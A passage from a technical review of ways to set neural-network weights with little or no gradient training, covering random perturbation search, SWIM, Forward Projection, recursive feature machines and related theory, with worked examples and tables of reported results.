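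Training of the hidden layer has to stop at an intermediate time, which grows with d. Suppose each step multiplies the component along the first hidden direction by 1, the component along the second by 0.8 and noise by at most 0.3. After ten steps, the noise has shrunk by a factor of about 170,000 or more and the second component by a factor of nine. After 50 steps, the second component has shrunk by a factor of 70,000, and all neurons point the same way. An eigenvalue routine returns both directions separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

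The proof assumes that the matrix reveals every hidden direction at once. Some targets, like the staircase functions described earlier, reveal certain directions only after others are known. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) handles these with a sequence of spectral estimates, each of which uses the directions found so far. The paper extends the generative exponent to several directions and proves that on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, are necessary for low-degree polynomial methods and sufficient for its own method. Zhang and colleagues didn't manage to extend their analysis of gradient descent to these targets.

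When a target depends on many input directions, there is no small subspace for a network to find. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied labels produced by a network whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, d. With 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, random features did worse than the best possible network of the target's shape, even with about three times as many features as that network has weights. That network had to align with the target's individual neurons, which takes on the order of d² examples, and for some targets ordinary training algorithms got stuck before reaching it.

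### Training only some of the neurons

Another way to limit adaptation is to train a proportion P of the hidden neurons and leave the others at their random values. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, bound the squared error of the best such two-layer network by a constant times

[(P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · m/log(m/δ)]^(−α)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the width, and α describes how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, with the i-th eigenvalue of order i^(−α). The constants κ₀ and κ₁ measure how badly the fixed and trainable neurons' distributions undersample the useful weights, compared with leverage-score sampling. A constant of 1 is ideal. In effect, a fixed neuron counts as 1/κ₀ of an ideal one.

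For ReLU units and inputs on a sphere, He and colleagues derive α = (d + 2)/(d − 1) and κ₀ = 4√2·τ(d + 1)/d, and take κ₁ = 1. The number τ scales the random biases. When it is large, many units are almost constant or zero on the sphere, which makes them poor features. Their main example has d = 5 and τ = 10, which gives α = 1.75 and κ₀ = 67.9.

With no trainable neurons, the bound is 67.9^1.75, or about 1,605, times as large as with all neurons trainable. Closing 90% of that difference means bringing the ratio down to about 161. Solving

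(P + (1 − P)/67.9)^(−1.75) = 161

gives P = 0.041, so 4.1% of the neurons are enough. The bound is still 161 times as large as for full training, however. Bringing it within a factor of two takes P = 0.67.

The 4.1% also depends on how poor the random neurons are. With τ = 1, the same calculation gives 38%. For small errors, He and colleagues also prove that the true mismatch is at most about half the κ₀ they use, and halving κ₀ raises the 4.1% to 8.2%.

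The theorem concerns approximation and doesn't address how much computation it takes to find the weights. Its "trainable" neurons are sampled by leverage score, which doesn't depend on the labels and doesn't help with targets outside the RKHS. The proof therefore compares two kinds of random features and shows that a few well-sampled neurons can compensate for many poor ones.

The experiments did train the chosen neurons, with the Adam optimiser for 12,000 steps on three functions of one or two variables. The networks had up to 15 layers, counting the output layer, and He and colleagues measured only training error. Most of the improvement usually came at small P. In a network with five layers of width 64 and the smooth GELU activation, training two neurons per hidden layer achieved 99.1% of the error reduction on the two-variable target, but the remaining error was still 375 times that of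 the fully trained network. On a rapidly oscillating target, training the same proportion achieved 74%.

Fixed neurons were still useful in these networks. With 32 trained neurons in each hidden layer of a six-layer network, adding 224 fixed ones per layer reduced the error by 94%. Some of this reduction may come from the extra incoming weights that trained neurons have in a wider network. Depth also lets a trained neuron change what the fixed neurons after it compute. In a three-layer example designed by He and colleagues, four trained neurons produce |x₂| and |x₃|, and 40 fixed neurons use these to approximate x₂² and x₃². The error bound is 2% of that for a two-layer network with the same numbers of trained and fixed neurons.

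### Choosing among random weights

Deleting some of a network's weights can also adapt it, without changing the rest. According to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a smaller network that performs as well as a trained one. This hypothesis grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin, in which the smaller network still needs training.

The proofs build each weight of a known target network separately. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, and the paths through two random layers have the products −0.41, 0.62, 0.15, 0.23 and −0.08. Keeping only the paths with products 0.15 and 0.23 gives 0.38. With n products there are 2ⁿ subsets, so the typical error shrinks exponentially with n, and reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) random products. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026)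 proves a similar logarithmic count for weights rounded to a grid.

*Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) traces how the required size of the random network fell. The first proof, in 2020, needed a random network twice as deep as the target, with a width of order D⁵L², where D is the target's width and L its depth. Later that year, another proof reduced the width to order D·log(DL). For a target with ten layers of 100 units, these widths are 10¹² and about 700, ignoring constants and the accuracy required.

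These theorems assume a trained network to copy, so they don't give a way to learn. Specifying the subsets of random weights takes about as much information as writing down the trained weights to the same accuracy. Without a network to copy, researchers usually give each random weight a score and adjust the scores by gradient descent, which is another form of training.

### Random search around pretrained weights

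Guessing small changes to good weights may work for large networks, even though guessing their weights from scratch is hopeless. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this on pretrained language models in *Neural Thickets*. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a model, adds different normally distributed noise to all the weights of each copy, scores the copies on a small set of problems, and keeps the best 50. These 50 answer each new question by majority vote. With 5,000 copies and 200 scoring problems, the search generates a million answers but computes no gradients.

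RandOpt mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies given the same training compute, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Evolution strategies also use random perturbations, but they combine the scores into an update and repeat. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with billions of weights this way in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. RandOpt has an advantage in the comparison, because it votes over 50 answers while the reinforcement-learning baselines give one. Gan and Isola found that voting also improves the other methods and that the gap then narrows with further training.

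They attribute the results to a "thicket" of specialists around the pretrained weights, which becomes denser in larger models. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained more from putting its answers in the expected format (19.0 percentage points) than from solving problems it had previously got wrong (12.3 points).

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed the weight changes. They left the model frozen and added a random but fixed bias to the scores from which it picks each next word or word fragment. They also tried ordinary random sampling with a majority vote and no selection. The table gives accuracy in percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights:

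| Task | Unmodified | Perturbed weights | Perturbed output scores | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

Perturbing the weights used 5,000 candidates, and perturbing the output scores used 1,000. Most of the gain comes from producing varied answers and voting. Selection matters more for weaker models, where it removes copies of the model that answer badly. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, but their results show the gains don't require it.

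*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether selected perturbed copies of a model still beat the original on new questions. On GSM8K, the search kept the best 20 of 300 perturbations for each of 18 models. In 12 models, at least one of the 20 still beat the original on held-out questions, but on average only about four did.

RandOpt also depends on pretraining. Gan and Isola found that it failed to improve GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights, and when they started from random weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. It can replace fine-tuning at most, and gradient descent produced the pretrained weights it starts from.

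## Hidden layers sampled or solved from the data

A gradient step or an eigenvector calculation can adapt one hidden layer to the labels. A deep network has several hidden layers, but the training examples give target outputs only for the last layer. Some methods set the weights of the hidden layers one layer at a time, starting from the input, using the examples and their labels but no derivatives of the error.

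### Weights from pairs of examples

Bolager, Burak and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling weights of deep neural networks*, draw hidden weights from a distribution that depends on both inputs and labels. They call the method SWIM, for "sampling where it matters". Each hidden unit gets its weights from two training examples, x₁ and x₂, with labels f(x₁) and f(x₂). SWIM builds a layer in four steps:

1. Draw a pool of candidate pairs uniformly from the training examples.
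2. Give each pair the score ‖f(x₂) − f(x₁)‖/‖x₂ − x₁‖, which is high when two nearby examples have very different labels.
3. For each unit, draw a pair from the pool with probability proportional to its score. Set w = s₁(x₂ − x₁)/‖x₂ − x₁‖² and b = −w·x₁ + s₂.
4. Pass all examples through the new layer and use the outputs as the inputs of the next one.

Least squares then gives the output layer's weights. In deeper layers, the score still uses the original labels, but it measures distance between the outputs of the previous layer and replaces very small distances with a constant.

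The numbers s₁ and s₂ set the unit's output at the two examples. For ReLU, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0 make the unit 0 at x₁ and 1 at x₂. For tanh, s₁ = ln 3 and s₂ = −(ln 3)/2 make it −½ at x₁ and ½ at x₂, so it crosses zero halfway between them. If the examples belong to different classes, the zero crossing acts as a soft boundary between the classes.

Take five examples at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Pairs with equal labels score zero. The pair (1, 2) scores 1, and the other five pairs score between ¼ and ½, so SWIM picks (1, 2) on 34% of draws, compared with 10% for a uniform choice. Suppose three draws give the ordered pairs (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 2). The formulas turn them into the units ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(2 − x) and ReLU(x/2). With a constant in the output layer, least squares finds

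f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x) − 2·ReLU(x/2)

which returns 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and rises in a straight line between x = 1 and x = 2. Ten random draws include the kinds of unit this solution needs about 89% of the time.

The score favours steep places only moderately. With 1,000 evenly spaced examples and a jump in the middle, 14% of pairs drawn using the score straddle the jump and are at most a tenth of the range apart, compared with 1% of pairs drawn uniformly.

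In high dimensions the advantage shrinks further. Suppose each input is 100 independent normal numbers and the label is its projection on one direction. All pairs of inputs are then about equally far apart, and the difference x₂ − x₁ lies mostly along irrelevant directions. The typical cosine between a unit's weights and the right direction is 0.10 for uniform pairs and 0.14 for SWIM's pairs. Adding examples doesn't change this, because each unit still depends on only one pair. Averaging the inputs weighted by their labels, as in the previous section, gives a cosine of 0.995 with 10,000 examples. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) also averages over the whole dataset.

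The scoring rule can also fail to help. *Random Feature Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies a version of SWIM to networks whose units communicate by pulses. One of its two rules for constructing weights from data consistently beat normally distributed weights, while the other beat them on some datasets and did worse on others.

### What Bolager and colleagues proved

For any fixed number of hidden layers, ReLU networks built from pairs of points can approximate every continuous function on a suitable bounded region. Imitating an ordinary network with one hidden layer takes at most six times as many units. Bolager and colleagues also prove a version of Barron's rate for targets that are averages of ReLU units. Let B be the smallest possible upper bound on the product of a unit's output weight and the total size of its hidden weights and bias. For every m and every ε > 0, there is a sampled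 network with m units whose squared error is below (3 + ε)B²/m.

Both theorems guarantee that good pairs exist in the region, but they don't bound the probability that SWIM draws such pairs. Bolager and colleagues have not proved that their distribution is the best.

Another theorem shows that rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling the inputs doesn't change the distribution of sampled networks if the labels stay the same, so this kind of preprocessing is unnecessary. Rescaling each input feature separately, which is common when the features have different units, changes the distances between data points and therefore the sampling.

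### SWIM against Adam

The largest comparison used the 72 classification tasks of the OpenML-CC18 benchmark. For each task, Bolager and colleagues tried one to five hidden layers of 500 units and chose the best depth separately for SWIM and the Adam optimiser. The two methods had comparable accuracy, but SWIM was faster on every task, by a factor of 30 on average, even though it ran on a CPU and Adam ran on a GPU.

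The Adam baseline was not strong. It used a single learning rate, trained for at most 100 epochs, and stopped after three epochs without improvement. To shorten Adam's training time, Bolager and colleagues also cut every dataset to at most 5,000 examples. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence about larger datasets, where a network benefits more from learning its features.

They also predicted the solution of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, at time 1 from its state at time 0. There were 9,000 training examples, and the errors are relative to the size of the solution:

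| Network | Adam: error | Adam: time | SWIM: error | SWIM: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.45% | 644 s | 0.09% | 20 s |
| Fully connected, on Fourier coefficients | 0.33% | 1,725 s | 0.11% | 16 s |
| POD-DeepONet | 0.16% | 4,217 s | 0.09% | 21 s |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.04% | 3,119 s | 0.09% | 387 s |

DeepONets and Fourier neural operators are architectures designed to map one function to another. SWIM needed 4,096 hidden units per layer for its results, while Adam's best fully connected networks had 1,024. Adam won only with the Fourier neural operator, whose convolutions SWIM can't sample. Bolager and colleagues had to replace them with fully connected networks. (SWIM has since found other uses in dynamical systems, for example in Čukarska, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2026), *Data-Driven Random-Feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-Time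 Systems*.)

For photographs, SWIM supplied only the last hidden layer. Bolager and colleagues froze three convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, then added one hidden layer and an output layer for CIFAR-10. With one of the three, ResNet50, SWIM's test accuracy was higher than Adam's above a width of 1,024, and at a width of 2,048 sampling was about ten times as fast. Gradient descent had produced the frozen features, so this result concerns only the final classifier. Sampled weights can also serve as a starting point for gradient descent, as in *Neural network initialization with nonlinear characteristics and information on hierarchical features* (2025).

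Extra sampled layers seldom improved accuracy in these experiments. For Burgers' equation, every sampled network did best with a single hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a second sampled layer lowered test accuracy unless both layers had about 6,000 units or more. In a test on a smooth function of up to ten variables, SWIM stayed accurate with three hidden layers, while random features became very inaccurate. With one input variable, random features were better than SWIM.

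### Forward Projection

SWIM chooses each hidden weight vector from a pair of examples. Forward Projection, from O’Shea and Rajendran (2026), *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, instead invents a target for every hidden unit and fits it by ridge regression. Let A be the table of a layer's inputs, with one row per example, and let Y be the table of labels, with one column per class. The method draws two matrices of normal random numbers, Q and U, and sets the targets

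Z = sign(AQ) + sign(YU)

where sign replaces each entry with +1 or −1. Then it solves

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀZ

and the activation function applied to AW gives the inputs of the next layer. New examples don't need labels, because they only pass through W.

The fit is linear in Z, so W is the sum of a fit to sign(AQ) and a fit to sign(YU). If the layer's inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the best linear fit to sign(a·q) has weights √(2/π)·q/‖q‖, which point in the random direction q. Each unit's weights are thus a random vector, as in the random-features method, plus the weights of a linear classifier. The signs in U split the classes at random into two groups, and the classifier is fitted to separate them.

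Both parts of the target matter. With ten classes, a target that depends only on the label can take at most ten different rows, so the weight matrix W has rank at most ten, and even a layer of 1,000 units responds to at most ten directions of its input. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, label-only targets did worse as the last hidden layer widened from 100 to 800 units, while random features did badly when that layer was narrow. Forward Projection beat both, as well as label targets with added noise.

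### Forward Projection against backpropagation

O’Shea and Rajendran compared their method with networks of the same architecture that Adam trained by backpropagation. They also tested local supervision, a method that trains each layer by gradient descent on the error of its own temporary classifier. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Task | Forward Projection | Random features | Local supervision | Backpropagation |
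|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| Promoters (DNA sequences) | 81.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 87.4 |
| Heart attacks from electrocardiograms | 86.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or automobile | 83.5 | 75.9 | not tested | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 48.8 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 54.8 |

Backpropagation performed best on every task. The gap was widest on the electrocardiograms, where Forward Projection made 2.6 times as many errors as backpropagation, compared with 1.2 times as many on Fashion-MNIST. Always answering "normal" on the electrocardiograms would score 73%. Forward Projection was the most accurate local method, but local supervision had a higher AUC on three of the four tasks on which both ran. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

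With very few examples, the ranking of the methods changed. Forward Projection had the best AUC of all methods with up to 40 training images per class, both for telling healthy retinas from diseased ones in eye scans and for telling apart normal lungs and two kinds of pneumonia in X-rays. With ten images per class, its AUC was 84.5% on the eye scans and 76.6% on the X-rays. Backpropagation reached only 59.7% on the same X-ray task, and its training AUC was also low, at 69.0%. On the eye scans with five images per class, backpropagation overfitted, with a training AUC of 86.8% and a test AUC of 61.8%. It regained the lead in telling aeroplanes from automobiles with 50 to 100 images per class.

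These few-shot networks started from random weights and had no augmented images. The comparison leaves out adapting a network already trained on many other images, which a hospital with ten scans per class would be more likely to do.

For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on Fashion-MNIST, Forward Projection took 0.34 seconds and backpropagation took 22.4 seconds, about 66 times as long. Forward Projection needs about 2.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications to fit a 1,000-by-1,000 layer to 60,000 examples, the same as one epoch of backpropagation on that layer. Backpropagation stopped after 11.6 epochs on average, so it did only about 12 times as much arithmetic. The rest of the difference in time presumably comes from how efficiently the hardware ran each method.

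### Class sums as weights

An even simpler formula uses only addition. In *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights*, Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) give each layer one weight vector per class, the sum of the layer's inputs over all training examples of that class. This sum is a kernel mean embedding, which represents the class by its average position in feature space. The activation function is the feature map of a Gaussian kernel, which they approximate with 300 random Fourier features.

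Multiplying an input by a class's sum gives the input's total similarity to the examples in that class. Each layer's objective rewards high similarity within a class and penalises similarity between classes. Wu and colleagues prove that the objective rises with every layer and approaches its maximum, provided that identical inputs always have the same label and each layer's kernel has a suitable width. In the limit, two examples have similarity 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues also used the objective to decide the number of layers, and stopped adding them once its normalised value passed 0.99.

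The maximum applies only to the training examples. On a dataset with random labels, the class-sum network reached 99% training accuracy and 45% test accuracy, as expected when there is nothing to learn. On five small public datasets with real labels, its test accuracy was between 94% and 100%, compared with between 79% and 100% for networks of the same width and depth trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy loss. Wu and colleagues took that width and depth from their own method, which may have put the trained networks at a disadvantage.

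The leading eigenvectors of a matrix that depends on the weights themselves are better weights for each layer than the class sums, but finding them takes several rounds because of that dependence. On CIFAR-10, the eigenvectors gave 93% test accuracy and the class sums gave 74%. The inputs were ten numbers per image from a convolutional preprocessing step. The neural tangent kernel also reached 93% on these inputs, so they already contained most of what a classifier needs.

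### Adding one neuron at a time

Barron's proof allowed a network to grow by one unit at a time, provided that somebody could find each new unit. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, turn a similar idea into an algorithm for deep networks:

1. Start with one neuron in each layer.
2. Compute the errors that remain on the training examples.
3. For every layer, search for the incoming and outgoing weights of a new neuron whose effect on the output correlates best with those errors.
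4. Add the best neuron found, with small weights, and retrain the whole network.

Neuron Pursuit still relies on gradient-based training. Gradient ascent from several random starts finds the new neuron in step 3, and gradient descent retrains all the weights in step 4. The method's correlation score also contains the derivatives of the later layers, the same information that backpropagation sends backwards. Kumar and Haupt designed the method to imitate gradient descent from very small initial weights, where neurons seem to become active a few at a time.

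In one test, Neuron Pursuit used 500 examples and two rounds to recover a target that combined two hidden ReLU units depending on three of 20 inputs. For addition modulo 59, it trained on 1,600 of the 3,481 possible sums and reached a small test error in 35 rounds. On 50 inputs spread over a sphere, it needed fewer examples than gradient descent with 50 neurons per layer for a target with three hidden neurons, but gradient descent did better on a target with nine. The method fails when no new neuron correlates with the remaining errors, as happens in deep linear networks and with ReLU on some targets.

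### Choosing targets for the inner layers

SWIM, Forward Projection and the class sums all finish each layer before starting the next. Each uses a simple relation between the labels and the current layer's inputs, but a useful intermediate feature may not have such a relation to the labels. XOR is a small example of this problem.

SWIM gives pairs with equal labels a score of zero, so it picks only pairs with different labels. In the four XOR examples, those pairs differ in exactly one input, so each hidden unit depends on x₁ alone or on x₂ alone. The same holds in the next layer, because the two examples in a pair differ only in the features that depend on one of the inputs. The network's output is therefore a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, which can't equal XOR at any width or depth. The diagonal pair (0,0) and (1,1) would give a hidden unit that depends on both inputs, but SWIM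 can't pick it because its labels are equal. This doesn't contradict the approximation theorem, which allows any pairs. Inputs scattered around the four corners would also give SWIM some diagonal pairs.

Forward Projection has difficulty with the same task when the inputs are −1 and +1 and the units have no biases. The labels have no linear relation to the inputs, so the label part of the weights is zero. The remaining part, fitted to sign(AQ), makes each unit copy one input or its negative. A second hidden layer can produce the right features, but only through its random part, because the label part is still zero.

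The class sums also vanish on these inputs, because the two examples of each class cancel. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that the data have already passed through a Gaussian feature map, which fixes this problem. If neighbouring corners have similarity k after this mapping, opposite corners have similarity k². Each example then has a total similarity of 1 + k² to its own class and 2k to the other. The difference, (1 − k)², is positive, so the classes separate. The labels here select a feature that a fixed nonlinear map created.

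Backpropagation changes each inner unit according to how the later layers use it, without a separate target for the inner layer. Training the layers together also lets an early layer keep a feature that is useful only once a later layer combines it with others. A method that fixes layers in order can't recover such a feature after discarding it. Forward Projection reduces this loss by encoding each layer's inputs in its targets, but part of the layer then has to carry random combinations of those inputs forward.

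This helps explain on which datasets the methods match trained networks. SWIM and the class sums do about as well as their trained baselines on small tables of measurements, and SWIM also does so on smooth solutions of an equation, where one wide hidden layer is often enough. On raw images, DNA sequences and electrocardiograms, Forward Projection was 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation, which can build up features over several convolutional layers.

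## Kernel machines that learn features

A recursive feature machine (RFM) is a kernel method with no layers, unlike the networks that SWIM, Forward Projection and the class sums build layer by layer. It fits the data, uses that fit to estimate which directions of the input matter, rescales the inputs to match, and fits again. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Science* published a later version in 2024.

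### The loop

An ordinary kernel treats all directions of the input alike. An RFM puts a matrix M, with one row and one column per input number, into the distance between two inputs:

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖_M), with ‖x − x′‖²_M = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)

This is a Laplace kernel, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. M starts as the identity matrix. Each round then has three steps:

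1. Solve α = K_M(X, X)⁻¹y, which gives the predictor f(x) = α₁K_M(x₁, x) + … + αₙK_M(xₙ, x).
2. Compute the average gradient outer product, AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the slopes of the predictor with respect to the input numbers at xᵢ.
3. Set M to the AGOP, or to a power of it such as its square root.

The slopes of f have a formula because f is a sum of known functions. They are taken with respect to the inputs, so the method never differentiates the error with respect to a weight. The j-th diagonal entry of the AGOP is the average squared slope of the prediction along input j. On tabular data, *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses at most ten rounds and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out examples.

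### Two rounds on four examples

Suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is the first coordinate, so the second is irrelevant. We use the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²_M/4) and divide M by its largest entry after each round, so that the kernel keeps its width along the more useful coordinate.

In the first round, neighbouring corners have similarity 0.368 and opposite corners 0.135. The solve gives coefficients of 1.157 for the two positive examples and −1.157 for the two negative ones. At (1, 1), the predictor's slope is 0.582 along the first coordinate and −0.269 along the second. The second slope is an artefact of the kernel, whose predictions fall towards zero in every direction away from the data. The slopes have the same sizes at the other corners, and their products cancel in the average. The AGOP therefore has 0.339 and 0.072 on its diagonal and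 zeros elsewhere, and M becomes diag(1, 0.21).

In the second round, distances along the second coordinate count for less, so the predictions fade more slowly in that direction. The slopes are now 0.582 and −0.095, and M becomes diag(1, 0.027). The effect shows at a new input such as (1, 3), where the right answer is 1:

| Fit | Second diagonal entry of M | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 1 | 0.28 |
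| After round 1 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| After round 2 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

All three predictors fit the four examples exactly, so training error gives no sign of the improvement.

The result also corresponds to a network, because K_M is the average over the random cosine units described earlier, with their weights multiplied by √M. After two rounds, the standard deviation of the weights on the second input is 0.16 times that of the weights on the first. The loop therefore produces a sampling distribution that suits the target.

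*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that when a target depends on only a few directions, the AGOP of a single kernel ridge regression recovers them. This holds even when the first fit is inaccurate because it captures mainly the low-degree part of the target. One update of M then amplifies those directions and leaves the others almost unchanged.

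### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues arrived at the loop by examining trained networks. For a layer with weight matrix W, the matrix WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction of its input. They proposed that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. This claim is called the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution). Later work allows WᵀW to be proportional to a power of the AGOP, WᵀW ∝ AGOP^s.

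Training on a single example x shows where the relation comes from. Let the network be g(Wx), with W starting at zero. Every gradient step adds a multiple of some column vector times xᵀ, so W always has the form cxᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is Wᵀ∇g, which is a multiple of x, so its outer product is also a multiple of xxᵀ and therefore proportional to WᵀW. If W starts at random values instead, WᵀW also contains a term from the initial weights, and the proportionality is no longer exact.

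The evidence for several examples is mostly experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tabular classification tasks. After they subtracted the starting weights, the median correlation between the two sides exceeded 0.85. The correlation was above 0.97 on four tasks for the first layer of networks that classified photographs of faces. Their proofs cover special cases, such as a single gradient step from zero, or a ReLU network whose later layers are random and infinitely wide. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, the *Science* version, extends the experiments to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) describes how the correlation develops early in training from simple statistics of the inputs and labels.

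The ansatz can also reveal what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the AGOP highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

The relation doesn't give the weights before training, because the AGOP on its right-hand side is computed from the trained network. An RFM replaces that network with a kernel predictor and iterates until the two sides match.

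### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a derivation. If training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the slope with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ is the slope of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns gᵢ into Wᵀgᵢ, which by the chain rule is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Hence

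WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

The theorem holds exactly for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, but only at convergence and with weight decay. Like the mean-field formula, it has the unknown weights on both sides. In ReLU networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, its two sides generally correlated more strongly than those of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the theorem still holds but the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights.

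The choice between the two matrices hardly affects predictive accuracy. An RFM averaged 85.2% accuracy over 120 tabular datasets with the theorem's matrix and 85.1% with the AGOP, compared with 83.7% for the kernel without feature learning.

Both versions also learned parities of four out of 50 bits from 50,000 examples in five rounds. There are 230,300 such parities, so by the counting argument for fixed features, a kernel chosen in advance would capture at most 22% of the variance on average. This limit doesn't apply to the loop because M depends on the labels.

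### Tabular data

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared average test accuracy on the 121 tabular tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 83.8% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Random forest, the best of 179 earlier methods | 82.0% |
| Trained fully connected network | 79.4% |

The RFM took 40 minutes and the networks took five hours on the same machine. The RFM led the network by 6 points, but the Laplace kernel alone led the network by 4.4, so feature learning accounts for about a quarter of the RFM's lead.

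Each round needs an exact kernel solve, which no longer fits on a standard graphics card beyond about 70,000 examples. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid this limit in xRFM by splitting the data first. They fit a small RFM to a subsample, take the top eigenvector of its AGOP, and cut the dataset at the median along that direction. They repeat this on each half until no part has more than about 60,000 examples, and then fit a separate RFM to each part. Splitting 500,000 examples into 16 parts reduces the arithmetic in the solves by a factor of 256, and only one part's RFM is needed to predict the output for a new input.

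The split can also improve the features. In one synthetic test, the target depended on three coordinates when x₀ was positive and on three others when it wasn't. A single RFM marked all seven coordinates as relevant, while xRFM split on x₀ and found the three relevant coordinates on each side.

On the 100 regression datasets of the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had lower error than all 31 other methods, including boosted decision trees, tuned neural networks and the pretrained model TabPFN-v2. It ranked third on the 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, it ranked first in regression and second in classification when compared with boosted trees and trained networks.

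By late 2026 xRFM no longer led. The top models on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, are tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They read the labelled rows of a new table as input and need no further training. According to Machine Learning Times, every single model above the best tuned boosted trees is of this kind, so xRFM ranks below those trees. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports ratings of 1,998 for LimiX-2-1016 and 1,971 for Kumo-Tabular, on a scale where a default random forest has 1,000.

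Users of such a model run no gradient descent themselves because its developers already did so in pretraining. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU-hours to pretrain a model that ranks 11th of 99. An RFM needs no pretraining, though xRFM's results depend on tuning its settings separately for each dataset.

### Images

M can only scale and mix pixel values linearly. It acts like a network's first layer, with no later layers to combine its features into more complex ones.

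An RFM can still do well when a linear feature is enough. Radhakrishnan and colleagues took 553 photographs of aeroplanes and trucks and added a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over the rounds, while a trained network went from about 80% to 99.4%. The loop can therefore find a planted clue, which is far easier than recognising a truck. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) computes the AGOP over small image patches, which gives kernel machines a counterpart to convolutional features.

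*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. On unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, kernel machines were nearly as accurate as networks. Under attack, they were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than networks with standard training in some multiclass tests. RFMs kept nearly all of this robustness, but further rounds of feature learning could reduce it. For tabular data, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proposes an RFM variant that resists such attacks better than the original.

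### Grokking without a network

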